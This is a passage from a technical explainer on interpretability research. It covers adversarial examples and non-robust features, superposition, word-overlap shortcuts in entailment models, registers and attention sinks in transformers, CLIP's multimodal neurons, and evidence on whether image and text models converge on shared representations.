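| After relabelling: accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4 | 75.9 |

Even with the ordinary attack, the visible content had more influence here than the invisible changes. When Nakkiran limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the invisible changes had more influence, and the network scored 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. He also trained a network on noisy black or white squares with 10% of the labels wrong. That task needs no fragile feature, yet a tiny change flipped almost every answer, because fitting the wrong labels had distorted how the network separated black from white.

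Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They noted that Nakkiran's examples did not fool other networks and that networks trained on them learned nothing useful, which supports the link between transfer and useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates examples that rely on useful features from those that do not. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights.

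Eric Wallace's comment raises a different problem of interpretation. He showed that a network can learn the real categories from another model's mistakes, without any adversarial changes, so wrong labels from a trained model can pass on some of what that model has learned. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer saw non-robust features as one case of a broader tendency to learn superficial correlations. Reiichiro Nakano found that style transfer looks better to people when it uses the features of a robust network.

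### Interference between features

In a rival account, adversarial examples result from interference between features in superposition. Suppose a target feature has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 100 others. Few of them are active in a normal image, so the network can suppress the interference with a small negative constant. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 makes the target appear to rise by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same linear calculation as before, with the overlaps between features as the weights.

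Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, but hesitated to apply this to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied how rarely the features were active. Rarer features led to more superposition and more vulnerability, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced the number of features per dimension, so in the toy models superposition and vulnerability could each influence the other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to interference, using toy models and public datasets.

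Nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only how superposition changes with robustness, not the reverse. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for superposition. With the same number of active latents, the error was lower for the more robust networks. Attacks also activated more latents. In the last stage of the network, a repeated attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

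Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another reason for the lower error, but the account from Ilyas and colleagues suggests one. A robust network doesn't use non-robust features, so it may have fewer features to store, and an autoencoder would then have less to reconstruct whether or not features overlapped. Unusual images of any kind might also activate more latents. The evidence from ResNet18 therefore fits both accounts.

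The accounts are also compatible. Gorton and Lewis propose that a new network can learn from the relabelled pictures because the changes contain interfering combinations of useful features. However, if each network packed its features arbitrarily, a change that exploits one network's overlaps should rarely fool another. In Nakkiran's test, over half of the ordinary attacks did fool another network. Superposition can explain this only if it produces similar overlaps in separately trained networks.

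### Word overlap in text

A language model can also learn a predictive pattern that people wouldn't accept as a reason, although text has no pixels to change invisibly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models answered "yes" whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This rule gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge".

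Training on MNLI, the usual training set, encourages models to use the rule because it is usually right there. Among MNLI's 392,702 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the pairs where it applies. They used templates to build a test called HANS, in which relying on word overlap gives the right answer half the time. HANS also tests narrower versions of the rule, such as assuming that any unbroken stretch of the first sentence must be true.

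BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was right at least 95% of the time when the second sentence followed from the first. When the second sentence didn't follow, BERT scored between 4% and 16%, depending on the version of the rule, where guessing would give 50%. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object had swapped places. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored about the same on both kinds of pair, at 75% and 77%.

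BERT probably had the information it needed, since it did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore mostly blame the training set. When they added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original set, BERT scored 100% on each part of the test. Results were mixed when they left some sentence types out of the additions. For example, when they added only passive pairs in which the second sentence didn't follow from the first, BERT got every passive pair wrong in which it did follow, so it may have replaced one shortcut with another.

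The weakness persists in models of this type. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scores 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. Its method for removing shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54.3%, with large differences between runs. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), finetuned models answered that the second sentence follows from the first for 94.7% of HANS pairs.

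In one reasoning test, the strongest large language models depend on overlap much less. *JustLogic* (2025) tests whether models can judge a statement true, false or uncertain from a paragraph. A simple rule that checks the paragraph for the statement and for standard negations scores 71.8%. On items where the rule can't help, weaker models lost much of their accuracy, while the strongest, GPT-5.5, lost very little. Its lead over Llama 3 70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points.

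Large models still use shortcuts, though. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that these models generally did better on inferences from metaphors when the two sentences shared more words. This is only a correlation, and sentence length mattered too. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examined whether a model that still answers correctly after whole classes of words are removed, or word order is shuffled, may have memorized the benchmark or may be using cues that remain. Eight large language models showed the same shortcut pattern on new items, which memorization can't explain.

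### Units without a human name

These results complicate the search for readable neurons. A unit might respond to one of the invisible patterns that help to identify cats. The photographs that activate it most might show cats and a few rugs that contain the same pattern. An annotator would see two unrelated things and call the unit polysemantic, even though it responds to a single property. Network Dissection would find no good label, because nobody could have marked the pattern by hand. Neuron 4e:55 is different, because people can at least see the V shape that Cammarata proposed as its name.

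Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce natural-looking explanations can hide such features. For example, the penalties and random shifts used in feature visualization suppress fine patterns. Some of the noise in pictures made without these constraints may therefore be part of what the neuron detects, but some of it, such as the checkerboard patterns, comes from the network's architecture.

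Researchers could also excuse any neuron they don't understand by saying it detects "a feature without a human name", but the relabelling experiment offers a way to check. For a neuron that responds to cats, they could add the pattern that excites it to photographs of other things, label them all "cat", and train a new network on them together with relabelled photographs for the other categories. If the new network recognizes real cats, the pattern is a useful property of cat photographs. If it learns nothing about them, as with Nakkiran's examples, the neuron's response is more likely a quirk of the original network. Switching off the neuron and testing the original network on unaltered photographs would then show whether that network uses the pattern to recognize cats.

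## Tokens that transformers reuse as storage

LOST, a program that finds objects by comparing the vectors at different image patches, worked well with an image network called DINO but poorly with its successor DINOv2, although DINOv2 did well on other tasks. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to a small share of patches whose vectors carry little information about the patch itself. Programs like LOST rely on each vector describing what its patch shows, and researchers who interpret vision transformers usually assume that it does.

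### Patches with very long vectors

In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a *norm* (length) below 100 at the output, but 2.37% were above 150. These outliers began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. Networks trained with labels or captions had them at a smaller size too, while the original DINO had none. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training cause them.

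The cut-off of 150 suits only this model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. That makes models easier to compare, but it labels some tokens as outliers even in a model where no token is unusual, so other tests have to show whether those tokens behave differently from the rest.

The outliers in DINOv2 lay mostly in plain background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. The network loses little if it overwrites such a patch. (Some of their positions had a more mundane cause. The outliers formed vertical stripes because the training code shrank the table of position vectors without smoothing it.) Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what the outliers contain:

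| Probe | Ordinary patch | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image, % correct | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet category, % correct | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Type of aircraft, % correct | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Type of car, % correct | 10.8 | 85.2 |

So an outlier token in a patch of sky holds less information about its own position and colour than its neighbours hold about theirs, but much more about which aeroplane is in the picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks learn to recognize redundant patches and use those patches' tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

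The remedy was to give the network spare tokens, called *registers* after the small memory slots in a processor. Registers start from learned values that don't depend on the image, and the network discards them at the end. Four of them add less than 2% to the computation. In networks trained with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches and the attention maps became smooth. A single register was enough for this, and it took over the outliers' role. A probe on it identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for outlier patches in a network without registers.

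The next table shows the effect on tasks that need information about each part of the image. DeiT-III is a vision transformer trained with labels, and OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. Segmentation assigns a category to every pixel, and its score is intersection over union.

| Without → with registers | Segmentation (%) | Error in estimating depth | Objects located by LOST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
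| DeiT-III | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

The large gains are all in locating objects, the task that had exposed the problem. OpenCLIP got slightly worse at it, probably because LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, where the outliers hardly showed up. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that outliers also appeared when Meta trained a vision transformer with 7 billion weights. Registers removed them, but a change to the attention mechanism left some in place.

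### Attention sinks in language models

Also in September 2023, *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues) described something similar in text. A chatbot keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, and deleting the oldest would save space in a long conversation. But when Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity rose to 5,158. (Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives the correct tokens, so lower is better.) When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

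In a related model, most layers paid a great deal of attention to the first token whatever it was. Xiao and colleagues call such a token an *attention sink* and explain it by the softmax function, which forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant must still put its attention somewhere. Suppose that 99 tokens have a score of 0 and the first token has a score of 10. The first token's weight is then

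$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+99\,e^{0}}=\frac{22{,}026}{22{,}125}\approx 0.9955.$$

The other 99 tokens share less than half a percent of the attention weight. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Deleting the first token does so much damage because the other 99 must then share the full weight. Each one's share grows more than 220-fold, and a head that added almost nothing now adds the average of 99 value vectors at full strength.

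The first token is a natural sink because every later token can attend to it. Xiao and colleagues also trained small models with an extra learned token at the start of every text, and these models needed only that token as a sink. This remedy is much like adding a register. They also tried adding 1 to the softmax denominator. A hundred tokens with scores of −10 would then receive a total weight of only 0.45%. But the model trained this way still relied on several of the first tokens.

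Another explanation for sinks is that they keep a model from mixing the information of different tokens too much, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. This is compatible with the softmax explanation, since a head that attends to the sink mixes in very little information from other tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) gives more direct evidence for the role of softmax. Models with up to a billion parameters did not develop sinks when their attention weights no longer had to add up to 1.

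### A few enormous numbers

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined individual numbers in the residual streams of language and vision transformers. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produces roughly 40,000 numbers in one layer, and at most four of them were this extreme. They always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They arose suddenly in layer 2 and stayed almost constant until near the final layer.

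To find out what these *massive activations* do, the researchers changed them in the layer where they first appear. Setting all four to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages over other texts left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these numbers being large, but they don't have to contain information about the text. They work like a *bias*, a constant that a layer adds to every input. The tokens that have them receive most of the attention, which adds nearly the same vector to every other token.

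This happens because the network normalizes every token's vector, rescaling it to a standard length, before each attention or MLP block. Take two tokens with the vectors (2000, −1500, 0.2, 0.5) and (2000, −1500, −0.7, 0.3). Rescaled to a length of 2, both become approximately (1.6, −1.2, 0, 0). The last two coordinates still differ in the residual stream, but the difference is tiny in the next block's input.

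Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the vision transformers CLIP and DINOv2 too, though not in a third, MAE. The activations again occupied fixed coordinates, but the patches where they appeared varied from image to image. Setting the two largest to zero in CLIP reduced its accuracy substantially, but setting them to their averages hardly changed it.

They then tested the idea that registers store information about the whole image. In DINOv2 models trained with four registers, they replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four model sizes. A probe can read the type of aircraft from a register, but classifying a photograph evidently doesn't require image-specific information in the registers. The test covered only classification, for which these networks have a separate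 token, so registers might still matter as memory for other tasks.

### Moving the outliers

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that produce the outliers. In OpenCLIP, the outliers appeared after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than 10 of that layer's neurons were consistently very active at the outlier patches. In DINOv2, the same was true of fewer than 25 neurons in layer 17. The researchers call these *register neurons*.

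To test whether these neurons cause the outliers, Jiang and colleagues took each neuron's highest activation in the image, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. This moved the outlier to the chosen patch, and the team could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Giving random neurons equally high activations didn't move the outliers, so the effect depends on what register neurons write to the residual stream. Switching the register neurons off instead reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%.

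They then moved the outliers out of the image patches and into an extra token, which started as a vector of zeros and was not used in training. This left the patches clean and improved DINOv2 almost as much as trained registers did. LOST located objects in 53.8% of images, up from 32.2%, and in 56.2% with the version trained with registers. OpenCLIP again gained almost nothing on this task.

Jiang and colleagues also used outliers to erase the text in typographic attacks on CLIP. These attacks succeeded on 50.5% of about 1,000 images. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the text cut the rate to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text in the image. This is stronger evidence than the probes provide that an outlier loses the content of its patch, because the rest of the network behaves as if the text were gone.

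### One phenomenon or two

| | Vision transformers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Where they lie | plain patches, different in each image | the first token, in some models also punctuation and words like "of" |
| Layers | from the middle or later | from soon after the start until near the end |
| After zeroing | accuracy falls by about 20% (OpenCLIP) | accuracy falls from 69% to 37% (LLaMA2-7B) |
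| With massive activations fixed at their averages | hardly any change (CLIP) | hardly any change |
| Information about the whole input | present, according to probes | impossible at the first token |

The clearest difference is in the last row. The first token of a text can't attend to later tokens, so it can serve as a sink but can't store information about the rest of the text. An image patch can attend to the entire image. Perhaps a patch that no longer has to represent its own content picks up information about the rest of the image whether or not the network uses it.

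Massive activations arise in a similar way. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early blocks create them in language models. In Llama 2 7B, an MLP block produces an output of roughly $\lambda(s\cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the token's rescaled vector, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a large constant. Because of the square, a token whose dot product with $s$ is ten times larger gets an output a hundred times larger. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention changes it in the same way in every text and pushes it towards $s$. In seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether massive activations form.

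I think the evidence supports a shared mechanism, in which a few components write a constant, very large vector to a token whose original content the network doesn't need, and attention heads attend to that token when no other token is relevant. The evidence for a shared memory function is much weaker.

### Designs without sinks

If heads use sinks to do nothing, they shouldn't need sinks when the network gives them another way to do nothing. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in a small GPT-2 its own learned key and value, which don't belong to any token. The model performed as well as before and developed no massive activations.

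Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output $y$ by a gate between 0 and 1,

$$y'=y\cdot\sigma(g),\qquad \sigma(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}},$$

where $g$ is a learned function of the current token's vector. With $g=-5$, the gate lets through less than 1% of the output. In a model with 15 billion weights, the version with a separate gate for each number in the output reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. The model also predicted text slightly better. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar contrast in the much smaller Pythia-410M, where the largest activation was 17,536 without gates and 378 with them.

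Massive activations and sinks don't always disappear together. When Qiu and colleagues put the gates on the value vectors instead, the largest activation fell to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. They describe this as no reduction in sinks, though it is a drop of more than a third. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* shows a clearer separation in language models with 7 billion weights. One change to the normalization cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, but sink frequency fell only from 46.0% to 42.0%, and perplexity hardly changed. So massive activations are one way to make a sink, but models that can't use them still form sinks in another way.

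Gates may also help with long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended their models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context test and the ordinary model scored 31.7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that neither this length nor the model's architecture matches what companies now deploy.

### What the vector at a position describes

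A token's activations don't necessarily describe the patch or word at its position, and assuming they do can also lead people to misread a second network that takes those activations as input. Jiang and colleagues studied a language model that answers questions about images using patch vectors from CLIP. It attended partly to CLIP's outliers, so a heat map seemed to show that the answer depended on empty background. Adding an untrained register removed these spots from the heat map without changing the model's average score on eight benchmarks.

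Massive activations can also distort measurements. In a sum of squares, one activation of 2,622 counts as much as about 170 million activations of the median size, 0.2. A sparse autoencoder could therefore appear to explain nearly all of the variance in a layer by reproducing a few constants, unless researchers exclude the tokens that carry them. Two unrelated words that both carry the constants also look almost identical when compared by cosine similarity.

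Gates remove the sinks from attention maps but create a new way to misread the maps. A head may put 90% of its attention on one noun while its gate is almost closed, so the noun has hardly any effect through that head.

Register neurons are also a problem for anyone who labels neurons by what activates them. The patches that activate such a neuron most would mainly show sky, walls and other plain surfaces, so an annotator would probably label it "plain background". That label might predict the neuron's activations fairly well, but it would omit the neuron's effect, which is to erase the patch's content and turn the patch into an attention sink. Jiang and colleagues discovered this effect by moving the neuron's activation to a patch that wasn't background.

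## Whether image and text networks arrive at the same representations

Image and text transformers both develop attention sinks, probably because both use softmax. They could share this mechanism and still represent a horse or a bridge in completely different ways. Some researchers believe that the representations are also becoming more alike, even between networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. Networks trained on both at once are easier to study, but their training pushes image and text representations together, so researchers can't use them to test whether the representations would become alike without that pressure.

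### CLIP and its multimodal neurons

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector of length 1, and both vectors have the same number of entries. During training, the program takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions, computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every caption $j$, and minimizes

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

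where $\tau$ is a small number that the network learns along with its weights. The full loss adds the reverse task, in which each caption has to pick out its image. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with each of three others. With $\tau=1$, the right caption gets a probability of 0.27, barely better than guessing. With $\tau=0.01$, it gets more than 0.999. An image's vector therefore doesn't have to lie close to its caption's vector, only closer than the other captions do. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one with the highest similarity.

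CLIP's training loss rewards using anything in an image that helps match it to its caption, including writing. This may be why CLIP has neurons that respond to an idea in several forms. Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described these neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), using feature visualization and the images that activated each neuron most. One neuron responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. OpenAI compares it to a neuron found in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

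Another neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers used this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to the picture. CLIP made the same kind of mistake when it took the apple for an iPod. As with the noodles pasted next to a frying pan, the researchers could predict an error from a description of what the network detects, and then produce it.

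CLIP recognizes some things that don't have their own neuron. It could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but researchers found no neuron for the city. The city also didn't seem to break down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". The researchers suspected that CLIP encodes it as a direction or a more complicated manifold.

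### Attention heads described in words

Because CLIP's image and text vectors share a space, researchers can use sentences to label parts of the image encoder. Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt did this for the vision transformer version in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023). Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final image vector is approximately a sum,

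$$z\approx\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}+\text{other terms},$$

where $c_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $l$ contributes, converted to the shared space. To describe a head, the researchers recorded its contributions for many photographs. They then searched a long list of short descriptions for the one whose text vector gives the direction in which the contributions vary most, removed that direction and searched again.

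For example, suppose a head contributes (3, 1), (0, 1) and (−3, 1) to three photographs. The contributions differ only along the first axis, so a description that points along this axis is chosen. The second axis gets no description, because the head adds the same amount along it for every image.

Many heads in the last layers had a theme, such as colours, shapes, numbers or places. When the researchers removed the contributions of heads that encode places from a bird classifier that had relied too much on the background, it made fewer mistakes on birds in unusual surroundings. This intervention matters because the search returns descriptions for every head, whether or not the head has a theme. The method covers only what a head adds directly to the final vector, not its effects on later layers.

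### Comparing networks by their neighbours

An image network and a language model that nobody trained together have no shared space, and their vectors may not even have the same length. Researchers therefore compare how each network arranges the same items. They take $n$ images with captions, and for each pair $i$ they find the $k$ images most similar to the image according to the image network, and the $k$ captions most similar to the caption according to the language model. *Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment* is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

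$$s=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathcal N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\bigr|.$$

If two of the ten images nearest to a picture of a lighthouse have captions among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, the lighthouse's score is 0.2. For unrelated networks, with 1,024 pairs and $k=10$, the expected score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used these settings on images and captions from Wikipedia. It compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision transformers trained in several ways, including DINOv2 and CLIP. It compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest score, since nobody knew which layers should match. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the image networks, in a roughly linear relationship.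 CLIP had the highest scores, as expected from its training, and lost some of its advantage after further training on ImageNet labels.

The highest score was 0.16, meaning that the best pair of models agreed on an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to full agreement is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

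### The argument from a shared world

Huh and colleagues propose that networks become more alike because images and text are both records of the same world. They compare the records to the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, and call the representation that networks approach *platonic*. Their mathematical argument applies to networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, such a network's dot products approach

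$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 5% and both in 2%, the fraction is 0.02/0.005 = 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, and that no two events produce the same ones. Then the probabilities are the same whether one counts images or captions, and so are the dot products. An image network and a text network would end up with the same similarities without ever seeing each other's data.

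"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why the representations of different networks should become more alike with scale. A network that has to solve more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. As an example from real data, the paper works out how similar colours are from which pixels occur next to each other in small photographs. The resulting arrangement resembles those in language models and in human perception.

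Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of one caption per image is unrealistic. A picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and any description of a solar eclipse leaves out some of what a person sees. The researchers expect the amount of information that images and text share to limit how closely the networks' representations align. In a first test of this idea, more detailed captions raised the alignment scores.

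### Larger collections of images

In a collection of only 1,024 image-caption pairs, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. For a photograph of a car, both networks may pick the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched collections of up to 15 million pairs. There, an image network can find a car photographed from the same angle while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices don't match even though both are sensible.

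For DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. The lower score is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million in the larger collection. Under the same conditions, pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the score for image and text stayed stable. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but differ in how they arrange the details.

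Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale. With $k$ fixed, the tenth neighbour is closer to the starting point in a larger collection, so the score measures agreement over shorter distances. This doesn't really contradict Koepke and colleagues' reading of the drop as a loss of agreement on details. Their reading is convincing because pairs of the same type agreed far better over the same short distances.

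Missing detail in short captions only partly explains why image and text networks agree less than two image networks do. Koepke and colleagues had the model Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between image and text networks improved with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then stopped improving, well below the agreement between two image networks. But even a long caption may omit what an image network uses, such as textures or faint patterns that people don't notice.

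In their ImageNet results, image and text networks agreed about as well within categories as between them, relative to the agreement between image networks. Agreement was measured by ranking the distances between photographs, or between captions, in each network and correlating the rankings. Over all pairs of items, image and text networks reached 51 to 58% of the agreement between two good image networks. Within single categories, they reached 77 to 85%. Between the averages of whole categories, the correlation was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar image networks.

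### Whether better models still align better

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with 55 language models. When they measured capability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, the trend did not continue among models stronger than any in the original study. A straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by common-sense sentence completion or by how well a model predicts text.

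The choice of captions may explain some of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares DINOv3 with 21 language models on several collections. It measures the language models' capability by their accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation of alignment with capability |
|---|---|
| Short web captions rewritten by a model (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Short, noisy Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
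| Long captions by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 |

Caption length explains little, since the shortened captions worked almost as well. Alignment seems to depend on whether a caption describes what is in the picture. It also correlated with scores on a science test, but not with scores on school mathematics, where knowing what things look like is of little use. All of these experiments used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they support the original trend at that scale but do not explain the drop in larger collections.

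The same study found that, on two collections with good captions, separately trained image and text networks scored above 0.3, and pairs of networks of the same type scored around 0.5. CLIP's own two encoders scored lower than the separately trained networks, even though CLIP is trained to match images with captions. Its loss compares images only with captions, never with other images, so it can match every image to its caption even if the images aren't arranged relative to one another as the captions are. A low neighbour score therefore doesn't rule out a good match between modalities.

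### Which measure of similarity to use

Neighbour overlap ignores most of the information about distances. Suppose one network puts three items at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and another puts them at 1, 4 and 9. The neighbours are the same and in the same order, but the geometry is different. Measures such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compare the sizes of the similarities between all pairs of items. A CKA of 1 means that, once averages are subtracted, the two networks' tables of similarities differ only by a constant factor.

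Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that such measures favour large models. With a fixed number of items, even unrelated vectors look more alike the more entries they have. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and the highest of many scores rises with the number of layer pairs, even if all the agreement is due to chance. The remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, compute the highest score again and repeat this 200 times. If $c$ is a threshold that at most 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

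$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. Both have a corrected score of about 0.14, so the correction removes the large model's apparent improvement over the small one.

Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

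The correction may remove too much. Shi and colleagues found that for one family of language models, it turned a positive trend in CKA (correlation 0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). They could predict the drop from each model's features alone, without comparing the image and text networks. When they compared fixed layers instead of taking the maximum, the correction did not change whether CKA rose or fell with model size. They consider the question of global convergence still open.

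You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once: the range of distances and whether their sizes count. To separate them, they connected all items in each network using the set of links with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that the image and text networks share. This overlap also grew with model capability. When they gave full credit only to links of similar length in both networks, the scores fell and the trend flattened, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones. The tree therefore adds little evidence about the overall arrangement beyond what the nearest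 neighbours show.

### Many captions for one image, and information without a counterpart

Neighbour overlap also depends on pairing each image with one caption. Koepke and colleagues used one collection with 11 generated captions for each photograph and another with 12 generated images for each text. If a text has 12 images, each image's nearest neighbours will mostly be the other 11, while the text's nearest neighbours will be texts that describe other images. The score fell as they added images or captions, even when they counted any image or caption of the right pair as a match. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, because a difference in how densely the images and texts are packed lowers the score even if the networks agree.

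Other tests support the view that much of the agreement concerns general content. According to *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), averaging the vectors of several images or captions of the same concept strengthens alignment. Averaging removes noise, but it also removes the details that distinguish one picture of a dog from another. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) reports that matching images and captions had higher similarity scores than obvious mismatches, but that mismatches with the same general subject and different details scored about as high as real matches.

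*Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) reports that separately trained encoders produce nearly perpendicular vectors, and concludes that their representations don't converge without explicit training. Perpendicular vectors alone don't show this, because each network's coordinates are arbitrary. Two networks could arrange all items identically and still produce perpendicular vectors.

A stricter test is whether a simple map can convert one network's vectors into the other's. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that no linear map can fully align existing image and text representations, because images and text contain different information. Two things may look alike but be described very differently, and no adapter can restore information that a network never received.

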